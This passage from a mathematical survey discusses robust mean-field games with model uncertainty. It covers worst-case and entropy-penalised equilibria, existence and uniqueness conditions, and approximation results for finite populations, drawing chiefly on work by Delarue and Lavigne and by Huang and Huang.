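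Their agents are penalized for the distance between x and Γm plus a constant target. A disturbance that shifts everyone by z changes this distance by only (1 − Γ)z. In the first of these examples, Γ is 0.8, so four fifths of the shift cancels. If the disturbance hit only one agent and did not change the average, none of the shift would cancel, and for a fixed plan of actions the limit on the horizon would fall to about 1.2. Uncertainty about a shared disturbance can therefore be less harmful than uncertainty about an individual one when agents mainly want to stay close to the others.

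Huang and Huang prove that the resulting policies form a robust ε-Nash equilibrium of the finite game. Nature chooses the worst f separately for each deviation an agent considers, so the result compares guaranteed costs, as the discrete-time theories do.

### Entropy and the population's law

In March 2026, Delarue and Lavigne returned to separate disturbances with the more general game mentioned earlier, in which nature incurs a penalty for reweighting random outcomes. When the penalty is relative entropy, reweighting amounts to changing the drift. The agents minimise costs, and the population affects them mainly through a cost g(x, μ) at the final date.

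For a given μ, nature's objective is the same as in a risk-sensitive problem. But the equilibrium condition differs, because μ must be the distribution of final states under nature's weights. In one example, an investor cares about wealth relative to the average investor. A pessimistic investor in this game assumes that the same pessimistic law governs everyone else's wealth, whereas a risk-sensitive investor would compute the average under the nominal law.

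Delarue and Lavigne write that, to their knowledge, this use of nature's law in the equilibrium condition is new. However, an earlier remark by Tembine and colleagues already puts nature's drift into the population's equation. Delarue and Lavigne contribute the theorems and a broader class of penalties and dynamics.

These concern competing agents. *Model Uncertainty Stochastic Mean-Field Control* (Agram and Øksendal, 2018) studies robust mean-field control, in which a single controller acts against nature, as if the whole population cooperated.

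#### Existence

The existence theorem assumes that the state moves linearly, that the cost of acting is strongly convex, and that g is convex in the state, continuous in the population, and limited in its growth. The agent and nature then have exactly one saddle point for each μ, so each trial distribution leads to a single new distribution that depends continuously on it. Schauder's fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium. The discrete-time proofs needed Kakutani's theorem because ties between actions or between worst rows allowed several responses.

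If actions do not affect the volatility, the theorem also requires little noise or a short horizon. In the simplest case, with no drift apart from the action and a penalty equal to relative entropy, the condition is 4Lν²T < 1, where ν is the volatility and L bounds the curvature of the costs. Some such limit is unavoidable, because an agent who never acts and has a terminal cost of ½Lx² has an infinite risk-sensitive cost once Lν²T reaches 1. The exponential of the terminal cost then grows at least as fast as the normal distribution's tails shrink. In this example the theorem's limit is four times as strict as necessary.

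#### Uniqueness

A short horizon is often enough for uniqueness in standard games. Delarue and Lavigne argue informally that this fails here, because the effect of nature's reweighting does not shrink with the horizon in the same way. Their theorem instead requires a joint condition on g, with two consequences. If only the weights on the states change, from μ to ν, then

∫ (g(x, μ) − g(x, ν)) d(μ − ν)(x) ≤ 0.

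For costs, this is the reverse of the monotonicity condition of Lasry and Lions. If only the states change, from X to X′, then

E[ (∂ₓg(X, μ) − ∂ₓg(X′, μ′)) (X − X′) ] ≥ 0,

where μ and μ′ are the distributions of X and X′. The reversed inequality restrains nature, which changes the weights, and the other restrains the agents, who move the states. Delarue and Lavigne do not know whether the two inequalities together imply the joint condition.

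One cost that satisfies it is

g(x, μ) = (λ/2)x² − φ(x) ∫ φ(y) dμ(y),

for a smooth bounded function φ with bounded derivatives and a large enough λ. If φ is positive in some region and zero elsewhere, agents pay less there when others are there too. The uniqueness theorem therefore suits agents who benefit from company, and generally excludes those who avoid crowds, for whom the standard theorem works best.

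The earlier game without choices shows the same reversal. Let the nominal probability of state 1 be ½, and replace nature's interval of probabilities with an entropy penalty of weight θ. If the payoff in state 1 is m − ½, nature responds to m with the probability 1/(1 + exp((m − ½)/θ)). This falls as m rises, so m = ½ is the only equilibrium for any θ. If the payoff is ½ − m, the response rises with m, and there are three equilibria when θ is below ¼ and one otherwise. A high enough penalty therefore restores uniqueness even when the sign is wrong. Delarue and Lavigne mention the similar approach of making g small, but prefer a condition that does not depend on size.

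#### Finite populations

In the finite game of Delarue and Lavigne, N agents play against nature, whose objective is the total cost of all agents minus the entropy penalty. An approximate equilibrium must therefore withstand deviations by nature as well as by the agents.

The lemma gives the usual result for the agents. Suppose that nature's reweighting leaves the total probability at 1, and that the part of g that depends on the population is bounded and changes at a limited rate. If everyone uses the mean-field policy, no agent can lower its cost by more than an amount that vanishes as N grows. But nature's weights stay fixed when an agent deviates, so the lemma shows only that the policy is nearly optimal under one particular law. It leaves open whether the agent's worst-case cost stays close to its mean-field value when nature can respond. Nature can respond in the theorem of Huang and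 Huang, but that theorem covers only linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Deviations by nature are harder to control because new weights can make the agents' random shocks depend on one another. Delarue and Lavigne replace nature's objective with a surrogate in which each agent's weight multiplies only that agent's contribution to the costs and to the population distribution. The surrogate is close to the true objective for large N if each agent's action and weight depend only on that agent's own starting state and noise.

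They prove two bounds for the surrogate, both for deviations of limited entropy. If nature changes the weights on one agent's noise, nature's total gain is at most Nε, where ε vanishes as N grows. This bound is weak because the total has N terms and the change mainly affects one of them, so it would hold even if nature's original choice for that agent were far from optimal. The second bound is more informative. Here nature may change the weights of all agents at once, and its total gain is still at most Nε, or ε per agent. This bound requires the population-dependent part of g to be the derivative of a concave function G of the distribution.
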